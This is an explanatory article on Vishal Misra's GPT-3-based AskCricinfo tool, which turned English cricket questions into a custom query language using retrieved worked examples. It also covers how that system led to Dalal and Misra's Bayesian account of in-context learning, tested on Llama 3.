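# Vishal Misra's GPT-3 interface to cricket statistics and its influence on their account of language models

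## From Statsguru to AskCricinfo, 2020 to 2021

In September 2021 the cricket website ESPNcricinfo launched AskCricinfo, which let users ask its databases statistical questions in plain English. Vishal Misra, a Columbia University computer scientist who had helped found the site in the 1990s, built the technology on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, more than a year before ChatGPT made such models familiar to the public. Misra could not explain why GPT-3 could do this, and their attempt to find out grew into a mathematical account of language models as Bayesian learners, systems that revise probabilities as evidence comes in.

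### Misra, Cricinfo and the Statsguru form

Misra came to language models from the study of computer networks. They earned a first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Mumbai and a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, then joined Columbia in 2001. Much of their published work models how senders on the internet adjust their speed to congestion and how routers should manage their queues. In a CV last updated in August, Misra (2026) also lists being on Cricinfo's founding team and serving as chief technology officer from 1993 to 1998.

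Volunteers ran Cricinfo then. In an A-to-Z history of the site, ESPNcricinfo (2023) traced it to students in America, Britain and Australia who could not follow cricket where they lived and swapped scores over Internet Relay Chat, an early messaging system. Volunteers kept the scorecards current and later typed in old ones. Misra coordinated the live scoring and the historical scorecard database, among other things. In the launch article, *Introducing AskCricinfo*, the site's editor-in-chief, Sambit Bal (2021), recalled that Misra's most famous contribution was re-engineering the live scorecard overnight during the 1996 World Cup.

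Statsguru, a searchable database of cricket statistics that has been public since about 2000, grew out of those scorecards. Users can look up a player's average by opponent, ground, span of years, or almost any combination of such filters. Accounts differ on who created it. In *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), an episode of The a16z Show, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Misra said "we" had created Statsguru. ESPNcricinfo calls it the brainchild of Travis Basevi, another early volunteer, and says it was built on an archive of scorecards first compiled in 1995. Misra's own CV lists the scorecard database but not Statsguru, so they probably contributed to the underlying data rather than the query tool.

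Statsguru could answer nearly any question about cricket statistics, but its range made it hard to use. Its makers could not expect fans to write database code, so they put every option on a web form. Misra remembers about 20 dropdown menus, 15 checkboxes and 18 text fields, and says that only a tiny share of cricket fans ever used it. Professionals, however, depended on it. Bal describes panic in a press box when Statsguru went down towards the end of a game, and calls it the cricket world's default tool for this kind of search, though "a bit overwhelming for the newbie".

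### What GPT-3 was in 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that OpenAI trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A user supplies some text, called a prompt, and the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary will come next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. After "The captain won the toss and chose to", most of the probability would fall on "bat" and "bowl", and almost none on "refrigerator". The software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce whole sentences.

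The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. For the original GPT-3 it was about 2,000 tokens, or perhaps 1,500 English words, and both the prompt and the reply had to fit inside it.

In 2020, OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so it might respond to a bare question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. It was useful because of in-context learning, the ability to do a new task from examples in the prompt. This required no change to the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. If a user wrote three English phrases, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English phrase, GPT-3 would usually continue in French. The same method worked with pairs of English questions and database queries. Misra got early access, which let them send prompts to OpenAI's computers and read the responses, but not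 inspect or change the weights.

GPT-3 had no connection to Cricinfo's records, which change with every match, and because it predicts plausible text, it would also produce plausible but wrong averages. If it only had to translate the question into a query, the database could supply the numbers.

### From a joke to a working system

Misra dates the project's beginning to January 2020. As they told it on The a16z Show, their friend Bal was visiting New York and the two went out for drinks. Misra had often urged the people who ran the site to do something about Statsguru, and when they said so again, Bal jokingly asked why Misra didn't do something about it. The idea stayed with Misra, and when OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of that year, Misra thought of using it as a front end for Statsguru.

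Bal's version, which doesn't mention drinks, starts with a tweet in which Misra tagged Bal and suggested that someone should use a new AI tool to make an interface for Statsguru. Bal replied, "I am waiting for you to do it."

Columbia Engineering's *Vishal Misra Develops Revolutionary Search Tool for Data-Hungry ESPN Cricket Fans* (2021) gave a third account three weeks after the launch. In it, Misra and Bal chat about why Statsguru is so hard to use, GPT-3 comes out "weeks after the conversation", and Misra sees on Twitter that the model can turn an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The first two accounts can both be true, since a joke in January could have been followed by a similar exchange on Twitter some months later. Columbia's "weeks" is harder to reconcile with a January conversation, because GPT-3 came out about five months later. Either Misra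 and Bal had another conversation closer to the release, or the wording is imprecise.

Bal and Misra agree that things then moved fast. Misra sent Bal a prototype within a few days. Misra told Columbia Engineering that after some experiments they realized GPT-3 could solve only 5% of the problem by itself. That number is an impression, and nobody has said what it is 5% of. After a few days of struggling, Misra came up with an architecture in which GPT-3 did one part of the translation and other language-modelling and parsing techniques did the rest. It relied on a store of worked examples and a small query language that Misra had invented for cricket.

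According to Columbia, Misra applied for a patent in September 2020. By October, on Misra's recollection, the architecture was working.

The public did not see it for another 11 months. Misra attributes the delay to talks with ESPN's lawyers and the work of making the system ready for production. They also needed more people, and formed a company, Ask Here First, with two former doctoral students, Abhinav Kamra and Hanhua Feng, who had both graduated in 2007 and had long experience of building commercial products. Columbia said the company's interface would work with any kind of database, including those in e-commerce and finance, and that a new customer could set it up in under ten minutes with a few training examples. It also reported talks and test deployments with several unnamed "Fortune-20" companies.

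A small in-house team at Cricinfo worked alongside Misra's. Bal wrote that the first answer to come through felt like magic, but that as expectations rose, the task felt hopeless on some days.

### What the launch version could answer

AskCricinfo launched alongside Bal's article on 15 September 2021. The trade site MediaNews4U published the press release the next day as *ESPNcricinfo Launches New AI-Powered Query Service ‘AskCricinfo’ for Cricket Stats and Trivia* (2021).

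The questions people put to it use some cricket vocabulary. An innings is one team's turn at batting (or one batter's), and the team total is the number of runs the team scores in its innings. Bowlers deliver the ball in overs of six balls each. The first version covered T20, the shortest of the main formats, in which each team bats for at most 20 overs. The first six overs in T20 are the powerplay, when the rules keep most fielders close in and batters can score more freely. The last four or five are the death overs, when batters take the most risks. The captains toss a coin before play, and the winner of the toss decides which team bats first. The Indian Premier League, or IPL, is India's professional T20 competition and the subject of many of the example questions.

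Fans could type or speak a question and get an answer in a few seconds. Bal's examples include the opening batter who has faced the most scoreless balls in an IPL powerplay, and the highest sixth-wicket partnership in the Caribbean league after a side lost five wickets for under 50. The system had to interpret the question, turn it into a formal query, and choose whether to send it to Statsguru, a separate ball-by-ball database, or the site's records pages.

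T20 came first because relatively more ball-by-ball data existed for it. The press release, as printed in Adgully's *ESPNcricinfo Launches New AI-Powered Query Service*, listed men's and women's internationals and leagues in India, Australia, the Caribbean, Pakistan, England and Bangladesh, and said the other formats and more languages would follow. It said access would be unrestricted only "for a limited period".

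Bal acknowledged the tool's limits. It answered from scoring data and did not give opinions, so a fan could ask who had taken the most wickets in the death overs but not who was the best bowler in them. It did not answer trivia questions, such as how many batters have made a hundred on their birthday, and it did not yet process some data, including the speed of a delivery and the type of shot a batter played. Bal asked users to spell names correctly, to write "Ben Stokes' bowling record" instead of "Ben Stokes' record", which could mean batting or bowling, and to press a thumbs-down button whenever an answer looked wrong.

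The team had given up on perfection, which Bal called unattainable, and aimed for accuracy instead, because there were millions of possible questions and, in Bal's words, "a million ways the engine can go wrong". Neither Bal nor Columbia gave an error rate for AskCricinfo at launch. Columbia's article describes Misra pushing the 5% "closer to 100%" but doesn't say how close.

Bal wrote that nothing like AskCricinfo existed for any sport or for anything else, and Misra has since called it the first real natural-language application on the internet to use large language models. Taken literally, Bal's statement is wrong. In 1961, a program called Baseball, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, was already answering typed English questions about a season of American League games, though it handled far less data and a much narrower range of English. A short Columbia News profile of Misra more carefully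 calls AskCricinfo "one of the world's first commercial applications" of GPT-3, which is consistent with the dates.

### Use, and what came after

Misra has claimed that AskCricinfo had about a thousand times the usage of Statsguru. No published figure supports this, and Bal's article, the press release and Columbia's account contain no count of users or queries for either service. A large increase is possible, since few people used the old form and the site could display the new one prominently, but the thousandfold figure remains Misra's estimate.

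As far as Misra's CV shows, the patent was still pending in August 2026. The CV lists an application for formulating database queries from natural language text, with Misra as sole inventor, filed on 1 October 2021 and published on 9 November 2023. It gives no grant date. Columbia reported a filing a year earlier, in 2020. That could have been a provisional application, a placeholder that an inventor normally has to follow with a full application within 12 months, though neither Columbia nor Misra describes it that way.

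Ask Here First is less well documented. The same CV has three entries for Misra's posts at Infinio, an earlier start-up, and none for Ask Here First. It is unknown whether the large companies that were testing Ask Here First's software became customers.

It is also unclear whether AskCricinfo still runs. The ESPNcricinfo history of March 2023, 18 months after the launch, has entries for Statsguru and a readers' question column but none for AskCricinfo. In June 2026 the site's Indian owner, JioStar, restored the old name. In its press release, *ESPNcricinfo is back to being Cricinfo* (2026), JioStar promised "AI-powered innovations" but did not mention AskCricinfo.

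Misra has meanwhile built a successor, a conversational tool called Cricket Lens, for the San Francisco Unicorns, an American T20 team in which they have a stake and whose analytics they oversee. In an interview for cricexec's *AI has arrived in cricket*, Misra said the idea came from watching coaches send questions through an analyst and wait for a reply, sometimes until the next day. Misra wrote most of the AI and the cricketing logic, and Feng, from the Ask Here First team, built much of the infrastructure. The public version, which appeared in 2026, takes follow-up questions and can, for instance, analyze the four balls before a dismissal to show how the bowler set the batter up. Misra now calls AskCricinfo "great for its time, but very basic" by comparison.

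## How the system turned an English question into a database query

### The first attempt

Misra's first attempt with GPT-3 failed. They told Columbia Engineering in 2021 that GPT-3 alone could solve only 5% of the problem. In a later essay, *Attention Is Bayesian Inference*, Misra wrote that they had asked GPT-3 to answer cricket questions and that it invented most of the answers.

Misra may have run two different experiments, one asking GPT-3 cricket questions directly and the other asking it to translate them into SQL. According to Columbia Engineering, Misra had noticed on Twitter that GPT-3 could turn English into SQL, and so would probably have tried translation first. That would have gone wrong for a separate reason, since GPT-3 could not know the table and column names in Cricinfo's database.

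The difference affects what the 5% means. If GPT-3 was inventing most of its answers, the figure could mean that it got about one question in twenty right. The 2021 wording sounds more like GPT-3 did 5% of the whole job and other software did the rest. Misra has published no test questions that would support either reading, so the number shows only that GPT-3 alone was far from good enough.

Misra described parsing as part of the design to Columbia Engineering, but their later accounts leave it out. On The a16z Show in 2026, they described a store of examples, a search and a call to GPT-3, but no parser. In 2021, Misra brought in Kamra and Feng because the design needed people who understood parsing and compilers, the programs that translate one formal language into another. Misra also told cricexec that a good-looking demo takes a weekend, while making it reliable takes a lot of hard work.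 The podcast account is probably accurate about the idea, but it omits much of the engineering.

### A small language for cricket

The design that worked gave GPT-3 a narrower job. Misra invented a domain-specific language (DSL), a small formal language made for one purpose, and had GPT-3 translate English into it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024), a theoretical paper by Misra and the Columbia statistician Siddhartha Dalal, prints a dozen questions with their DSL translations.

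A DSL query is a list of fields, each with one or more values in square brackets. It looks much like JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. For example, "Person0 batting record in the powerplay overs in the Tournament0", where Person0 and Tournament0 stand in for real names, translates to:

`{'batsman': ['Person0'], 'overs_type': ['powerplay'], 'tournament': ['Tournament0'], 'type': ['batting']}`

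Here `type` sets the kind of record, and the other three fields limit the query to one batter, one phase of the innings and one competition. Further fields cover the season, the match result, the toss result, how to group the figures and what to rank them by.

English is looser than this. The dozen examples translate the word "against" in three different ways. In a question about one player's batting against another in the death overs, the players go into the `batsman` and `bowler` fields. If the question leaves open who is batting, they go into `player` and `opponent`, and the `type` becomes `primaryrole`, which presumably makes the software use the player's main role, batting or bowling. An all-rounder does both, which may be why Bal chose Ben Stokes to show users how to be specific. In a question that compares a player's record in one season against another, both seasons go into the same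 `season` field.

For a team's batting average in the powerplay, the DSL query lists the team as the *opposition* and selects the bowling view, apparently because the database finds that figure through the sides that bowled at the team. This can't be guessed from the English question, so GPT-3 would have needed an example.

A likely reason for inventing a domain-specific language (DSL) instead of using SQL is that one short query could then go to several kinds of database. AskCricinfo could look for answers in three places, and Columbia Engineering reported that Misra's interface worked with SQL databases, non-SQL databases and web services that take requests from other programs. The DSL's fields also resemble the options on a search form like Statsguru's, so a query may have been close to a filled-in form.

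### From question to answer

The system relied mainly on a store of about 1,500 English questions, each with its DSL translation, which Misra prepared in advance. The remaining steps ran after a fan typed a question.

Dalal and Misra explain in a footnote that generic labels replace the names of players, tournaments and venues in the published examples, so "Virat Kohli" might become Person0 and "IPL" Tournament0. They give no reason, but there are several possible ones. One stored question about Person0 can serve for every cricketer. A search for similar questions will match on what the fan wants to know rather than on who the question is about. GPT-3 also never has to copy out a name that it might get wrong, or that belongs to a player who debuted last week. Because the labels appear in the English questions as well as in the translations, the system must have replaced the names before GPT-3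 received anything. Some other part of the system had to recognize the names, presumably by checking them against Cricinfo's own lists, which would explain why Bal asked users to spell them correctly.

The system then ran a semantic search, which finds stored texts by closeness of meaning rather than by shared keywords. Such a search usually turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers. Willison (2023), in *How to implement Q&A against your documentation with GPT3, embeddings and Datasette*, compares this to latitude and longitude, two numbers that locate a place on a map and can be used to calculate its distance from another place. With a much longer list of numbers, a program can do the same for texts, and those with similar meanings end up close together. A question about the "biggest total in defeat" should then be close to one about the "highest losing total", although the only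 word they share is "total". Misra has said that the system picked the closest few questions, but not how many or how it measured closeness.

The search was necessary because GPT-3's context window held only about 2,000 tokens. A question and its translation take up very roughly 60 tokens in the published examples, so the full store would have needed about 90,000, some 45 times the limit. The software therefore sent only the selected pairs, each question followed by its translation, and then the fan's question.

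GPT-3 then completed the text with a translation of the fan's question. Misra has described these steps, from the store to the completion, on The a16z Show. The system still used GPT-3 in the months after ChatGPT's release, when Misra mentioned it in a Columbia University round-up of professors' views on the chatbot.

The steps between GPT-3's completion and the answer are less certain. Bal's launch article confirms that the system chose a database, sent the query there and returned the result. Ordinary software would first have had to check that GPT-3 had produced a valid query, replace the labels with the real names, and convert the fields into a form the database accepted. This is an inference, though a team would want compiler specialists for such work. No account mentions a second call to GPT-3 to write up the result, so the figures probably went straight from the database to the page.

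With this arrangement, if GPT-3 mistranslated a fan's question, the database would still return an accurate statistic, but for a different question. That mistake is better than an invented number, but it can be harder to spot.

### One translation in full

Dalal and Misra's first example uses the question "highest losing team total in Tournament0". In cricket terms, it asks for the most runs that a side in this competition has scored in an innings and still lost the match. The prompt begins with four solved questions:

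| Pair | Question | What it asks for | DSL translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tournament0 team with best win loss record after losing the toss | The side that has coped best with losing the toss | `{'orderby': ['win_loss_ratio'], 'toss': ['lost'], 'tournament': ['Tournament0'], 'type': ['team']}` |
| 2 | lowest team total | The fewest runs by any side in an innings | `{'groupby': ['innings'], 'orderby': ['runs'], 'sortorder': ['reverse'], 'type': ['team']}` |
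| 3 | biggest Tournament0 total in defeat | The most runs by a side that lost | `{'groupby': ['innings'], 'orderby': ['runs'], 'result': ['loss'], 'tournament': ['Tournament0'], 'type': ['team']}` |
| 4 | highest scores by Team0 | One side's largest totals | `{'groupby': ['innings'], 'orderby': ['runs'], 'team': ['Team0'], 'type': ['team']}` |

The new question follows, and the model completes it with:

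`{'groupby': ['innings'], 'orderby': ['runs'], 'result': ['loss'], 'tournament': ['Tournament0'], 'type': ['team']}`

- `groupby: innings` treats each innings as a separate entry. Without it, the database might add up a team's runs over many matches.
- `orderby: runs` ranks those innings by runs scored. Pair 2 needs an extra field, `sortorder: reverse`, to put the lowest first, so the usual order must be highest first, and the model rightly leaves the field out.
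- `result: loss` keeps only innings by sides that lost the match.
- `tournament: Tournament0` restricts the search to one competition. The software would later replace the label with a name such as the IPL.
- `type: team` asks for team totals and not the scores of individual batters.

The third field is the difficult one. The new question and pair 1 both contain the word "losing", but in pair 1 it refers to the toss. Pair 3 has the right meaning but uses the word "defeat". The model has to match the meaning instead of the word. It does so here, but it chose the toss when Dalal and Misra replaced pair 3 with an irrelevant example.

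When pair 3 is present, the correct output is a copy of its translation, since the two questions mean the same thing. The paper's other example is harder. It asks for a player's batting record in the powerplays and names two tournaments, which none of its eight solved pairs does. One pair has two seasons inside a single set of brackets, and the completion lists the two tournaments the same way. The paper prints this completion twice, and one version has an extra field that groups the figures by phase of the innings. The table a fan saw would probably have depended on which version the model produced.

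These examples illustrate the DSL and are not logs from AskCricinfo. For the demonstrations in the paper, Dalal and Misra used Llama 3, whose weights are public. They may have chosen the example pairs by hand.

### Was it retrieval-augmented generation?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant stored material and giving it to a model to use in its output. It later became a standard way to connect language models to company documents and other private or recent information. Misra's essay calls the cricket system "an early form" of RAG. On The a16z Show, Misra called it the first known implementation, "at least to me".

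The stronger claim is wrong if taken literally. In February 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3, *REALM*, by Guu and colleagues, described a language model with a searchable collection of documents attached. *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, from later that year, explains how REALM works. During training, the model uses the documents to fill in a missing word in a sentence. After training, it answers a question by finding a few documents with embeddings similar to the question's and selecting a stretch of their text.

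Lewis and colleagues introduced the name in May 2020, three months after REALM, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system wrote its own answers instead of copying out a passage. They further trained a model that could already generate text, together with the part that does the searching. According to *Retro-li* (2024), the system searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 100-word passages. It gave more factual and specific responses than a similar model without retrieval, and its makers could update its knowledge by swapping in a new collection.

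In both of these systems the retrieved text supplies facts, but the examples Misra's system retrieved contained no cricket statistics. If a fan asked for the highest losing total in the IPL, a document-retrieval system would search for an article that gives the figure and have the model answer from it. Misra's system searched for a solved question of the same kind to show GPT-3 what a translation should look like, and the figure came from a database after GPT-3 had finished. The database query was not retrieval for the model either, because its result apparently never entered a prompt.

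The two approaches also go wrong in different ways. Willison, a software developer, built a document-retrieval system on GPT-3 that answered questions using 3,000 posts from a personal blog. When asked about the big grey box at the top of a utility pole, GPT-3 gave a reasonable answer from its training, although the blog had never discussed the subject.

Misra's method is much closer to the one in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, which Liu, Shen and colleagues released in January 2021. They found that GPT-3's results depended heavily on which examples went into the prompt. When GPT-3 classified texts as positive or negative, its accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random selections of examples. They therefore turned every stored example into an embedding, found the ones nearest to the new question, and put those in the prompt with their answers. Misra describes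 doing essentially the same for cricket.

The choice of examples made a large difference. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 got 46% right with the ten nearest examples in the prompt and 31% with the ten farthest. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the search was enough without GPT-3, by taking a majority vote among the nearest examples' answers. On film reviews this scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while GPT-3 with similar examples reached 92%. Results also improved as the store of examples grew, which would have given Misra a reason to write 1,500 pairs rather than 50.

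Liu and colleagues say that earlier retrieval-augmented models inspired their method, citing 2018 work by Hashimoto and colleagues. They also mention "retrieve-and-edit" systems, which start from a stored example close to the new input. Names for the method vary. *STAYKATE* (2024), which adopts it, calls it dynamic example selection, while some developers of database tools call it RAG.

Misra may have a narrower claim to priority. They remember the system working in October 2020, three months before Liu and colleagues published, and Columbia's report of a patent application that September gives the date some support. But in 2021 neither Bal nor Columbia Engineering mentioned a search for similar examples, so the date Misra added that step rests mainly on Misra's own recollection. The evidence supports calling AskCricinfo an early commercial use of example retrieval with GPT-3, which Misra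 probably worked out independently, but it does not show that other researchers learned the technique from Misra or that nobody else was using it privately.

Misra's qualifier "at least to me" is a believable description of what he knew in 2020. Willison had been calling the document version "the semantic search answers pattern", and learned only after publishing his post in January 2023 that it already had a name, which came from a paper then more than two years old.

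## How the cricket query language became a model of in-context learning

Once the cricket system worked, Misra wanted to know why. GPT-3 was completing queries in a language Misra had made up. As they said on The a16z Show, the model had not seen this language "until milliseconds ago". Misra read *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, and other papers on network design. These explain how a network computes its output, but Misra could not find an explanation in them of why a network trained to continue text should pick up a new notation from a few examples.

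More than three years later, Dalal and Misra (2024) offered a first answer in *The Matrix*, released in February 2024. They expanded it that September as *Beyond the Black Box*, which contains the cricket examples. The February version does not mention cricket and makes its case with two abstract labels, A and B. The evidence that cricket led to the theory is therefore mostly Misra's own account. The speaker's biography in a talk announcement from MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, also titled *The Matrix*) likewise places the GPT-3 application before the modelling.

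### A row for every prompt

Dalal and Misra begin by imagining a matrix with one row for every possible prompt and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is the next-token distribution for its prompt.

Their example is a prompt with the single word "protein". Nearly all the probabilities in its row are close to zero, but "synthesis" and "shake" are both reasonably likely. Adding either word leads to a different row, where the likely next words come from biology after "protein synthesis" and concern exercise and the gym after "protein shake".

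No computer could store the whole matrix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, it would have 50,000^8,000 rows, a number more than 37,000 digits long. Most rows are for gibberish prompts, and most entries in the remaining rows are close to zero, but the matrix would still be far too large without them. In Dalal and Misra's account, a language model is a compressed approximation of this matrix. The approximation is imperfect because the training text is only part of what people write and the compression loses detail.

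The approximation also has to produce rows for prompts that never occurred in training. To handle these, Dalal and Misra prove that prompts with nearby embeddings get similar next-token distributions, provided that the mapping from embeddings to distributions preserves averages. An embedding halfway between those of two prompts would then map to a distribution halfway between theirs. This assumption can only be roughly true, since real networks contain many steps that do not preserve averages.

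The size of the matrix is a poor guide to what models can do. Raising the prompt limit from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens adds a huge number of rows, but nearly all of them are gibberish too, and a model doesn't need to represent them. Dalal and Misra argued in the February version that models would be unlikely to stay as accurate with so many more rows. The September version leaves that section out.

### How a few examples can outweigh training

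The matrix describes what a language model computes, but any program that predicts the next word could be described the same way. Dalal and Misra explain in-context learning as Bayesian updating, which means using evidence to revise starting probabilities (the prior) into new ones (the posterior). In their account, training supplies the prior, the prompt is the evidence, and the next-token distribution is the posterior.

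They work this out for a model that has learned to use one label and meets another in the prompt. Suppose it has learned to mark cheerful film reviews "positive", but the examples in the prompt mark them "foo". The prior is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. It has two settings, a for the old label and b for the new one, which work like counts of past sightings. Before any examples, the new label has probability b/(a + b). Each example that uses the new label adds one to its count, so after n examples:

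`P(new label) = (b + n) / (a + b + n)`

Dalal and Misra calculate the result for two priors:

| Examples of the new label | Probability if a = 0.3, b = 0.01 | Probability if a = 3, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.508 |

After three examples, the first prior gives 3.01/3.31, or 0.909, and the second gives 3.1/6.1, or 0.508. Both start at the same value, because a is 30 times b in each. They differ in the sum a + b, which measures how much past experience the new examples have to outweigh. The sum is equivalent to about a third of an example for the first prior and about three examples for the second. The second prior would need 30 examples to reach 0.909.

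Dalal and Misra use this difference to explain why larger models adapt better. They cite a 2023 study by Jerry Wei and colleagues, who found that large models coped better than small ones when a prompt swapped the usual labels or replaced them with unrelated words. They reason that a larger model has spread its knowledge over more labels, which leaves a smaller a + b for any two of them. But they chose the numbers in the tables and did not measure a + b in any model. The opposite also sounds plausible, since a model trained on more text has seen the old label more often and might be harder to change. The formula shows how three examples could be enough, but it does not show that size is the reason. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a May 2026 survey of open problems, still treats the link between a model's capacity, the diversity of its training data and its ability to generalize as a fundamental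 question.

The Beta distribution covers only two labels, while a language model can have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta's counting rule to more than two outcomes. Dalal and Misra prove that a mixture of Dirichlet distributions can approximate any continuous, bounded prior, so the method does not depend on the Beta's particular shape.

### From single labels to whole queries

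A cricket query involves many connected choices. In the September version, Dalal and Misra treat its translation as a matter of matching pieces: "most sixes" in a question, for instance, corresponds to `'orderby': ['sixes']` in the query. Their procedure for a new question has four steps:

1. Find the solved question in the prompt that is most probable given the new one. Under their formula, shared words raise the score, and rare shared words raise it most.
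2. Copy the parts of its translation that correspond to the shared words.
3. Set those words aside and search again with the words left over.
4. Stop when no words are left, and join the copied parts into one query.

Two of the four solved pairs from the worked translation above together contain the whole answer to an invented question, "lowest Tournament0 total in defeat". The closest pair, "biggest Tournament0 total in defeat", supplies the tournament, the lost match and the ranking of innings by runs. The other, "lowest team total", supplies `'sortorder': ['reverse']` for the word "lowest".

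Dalal and Misra assume that every word in the question, or a close synonym, appears with its translation in at least one example in the prompt. If part of the question is missing from the examples, they write, in-context learning "will not work" and the model will generate an incorrect answer.

In AskCricinfo, the semantic search had to provide this coverage. A search for overall closeness can fail if it returns several near-copies of one question that all lack the same detail. Dalal and Misra's procedure suggests fixing this by choosing later examples to cover the parts that earlier ones missed. No account of AskCricinfo mentions this method.

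The real query language does not fit the assumption perfectly. Translating a question about a team's batting average requires the bowling view, but no word in the question corresponds to it. The word "highest" has the reverse problem, because its correct translation adds no field.

### What happened on Llama 3

To see whether a real model behaved as their theory suggested, Dalal and Misra modified a program that runs Llama 3 to display the probability of every token in both the prompt and the completion. Their figures shade tokens from red (improbable) to green (probable).

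They gave Llama 3 the prompt from the worked translation, which ends with "highest losing team total in Tournament0". The DSL tokens were mostly orange and red in the first translation. By the third, Llama 3 assigned them high probabilities, and it completed the new query almost entirely in green. The only visible uncertainty was whether to put a space after a comma. A second prompt with eight solved pairs gave a similar result, with real uncertainty only about the order of two fields.

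The English questions stayed orange and red throughout, because an English sentence can continue in many ways. This shows that the model was not simply growing more confident about everything as the prompt got longer. Some increase in confidence in the translations would be expected anyway, because brackets, quotation marks and field names recur in every one, and a program that only tracked repetition would also get better at predicting them. Dalal and Misra did not calculate what the Bayesian formula predicts for each token and compare it with Llama 3's figures, so their result fits the theory without testing it closely. Misra later tried to test it more closely with small training tasks whose correct answers can be calculated.

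The more informative trial was one that went wrong. Dalal and Misra took out "biggest Tournament0 total in defeat", the only example about losing a match, and put in an irrelevant one about hitting sixes. Llama 3 then produced:

`{'groupby': ['innings'], 'orderby': ['runs'], 'sortorder': ['reverse'], 'toss': ['lost'], 'tournament': ['Tournament0'], 'type': ['team']}`

The correct query has `'result': ['loss']` where this one has `'toss': ['lost']`. The prompt had no example of a lost match, so the model used the nearest thing there, a lost toss. Dalal and Misra attribute the mistake to this gap and regard this kind of guess as the cause of hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods.

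The query contains a second error, which they do not discuss. The field `'sortorder': ['reverse']` puts the lowest totals first, although the question asks for the highest, so a fan would have received the lowest score by a side that lost the toss. Missing coverage explains this error less easily, because the prompt still included "highest scores by Team0", whose translation has no such field. The model may have copied the field from "lowest team total", which shares two words with the new question. Leaving a field out may also be harder to learn than adding one. One question and one substitution are too little evidence to determine the cause.

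Dalal and Misra also tested ordinary prose by inserting an invented Federal Reserve chairman, Ramesh K Sitaraman, into a news story. Llama 3 used the name confidently when it continued the text. A prompt can therefore supply information, true or false, as well as a notation. They suggest that it might be best to train models only on language and logic and provide most knowledge through the prompt. The cricket system had separated knowledge from the model more strictly by leaving the statistics in a database.

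### The GPT-3 figures and TokenProbe

On The a16z Show, Misra recalled an earlier version of the cricket experiment, saying that "the first paper" had shown GPT-3's probabilities for the cricket queries. By their account, the DSL tokens had extremely low probabilities at the first example because GPT-3 was predicting an answer in English. Their probabilities rose with each example, and by the final query the correct tokens had probabilities close to 100%.

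Neither version of the paper contains these figures. Misra may have been recalling unpublished trials, since they said OpenAI's interface used to display token probabilities. The pattern they described matches the Llama 3 result, but the GPT-3 numbers are a recollection that nobody can check.

Misra built a replacement because OpenAI's display was no longer available. In summer 2024, *Diving Deep*, by Kerfoot, Rahman and colleagues, described what was apparently a forerunner, made by high-school and university students working with Misra. It ran Llama 3 and GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and also showed probabilities rising as a prompt included more solved queries.

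The public tool is TokenProbe, which Columbia University hosts. A user enters a prompt and sees the probability of each token and its alternatives. According to Misra, it also shows the entropy of each distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread and is low when a few tokens have most of it. Misra credits a donation from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind the podcast, for the computers that run it. Students in Misra's classes use TokenProbe to test their own query languages.

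The built-in examples cover films, computer code, news and cricket. One cricket example turns "What was MS Dhoni's batting average in IPL 2023?" into a query with the fields `player`, `stat`, `tournament` and `year`. The notation is simpler than AskCricinfo's, and someone who had never seen it could probably guess most of it.

### Did the examples teach GPT-3 a language?

AskCricinfo's query language was easier for GPT-3 to guess than Misra's account suggests. It was new, but it looked like JSON, which is common in public code, and its fields were mostly English words such as `tournament` and `result`. The general task was not new either. Misra told Columbia Engineering that GPT-3 could already turn English into SQL. The model may have recognized a familiar kind of task and needed the examples only for the details.

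Researchers call these two possibilities task recognition and task learning. The Stanford AI Lab makes a case for recognition in a blog post that presents a 2021 theory by Xie and colleagues. In this theory, which is also Bayesian, the examples help a model locate a concept it learned in training, such as sorting news by topic.

The post's main evidence comes from an experiment by Min and colleagues on 12 models, including the largest GPT-3. They used 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, and replaced the answers in the prompt's examples with random ones from the same list of options. Performance barely dropped. But it fell by as much as 16 percentage points when they either took the example inputs from unrelated text or replaced the answers with random English words. On these tasks, the examples mostly showed the models what sort of input and output to expect.

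Llama 3's mistake over the toss shows that the cricket examples did more than remind the model of a query language it already knew. If it had known the language, it could have supplied `'result': ['loss']` from memory, but it needed to see the field in the prompt. It is unclear whether it also needed to see the field beside the right question. Since the fields are English words, a model might connect "losing" with `'result': ['loss']` even if someone had shuffled the translations. Dalal and Misra did not try shuffling them, nor did they try replacing the field names with meaningless strings to remove the help from English.

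Some tasks do require learning from the pairs. The Stanford post describes an experiment in which GPT-3 almost perfectly learned an unnatural scheme that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports. The scheme can't have been common in its training text, and the pairing of inputs with labels did matter. The post suggests that a model might handle such cases by combining familiar operations, such as swapping labels, in a new way.

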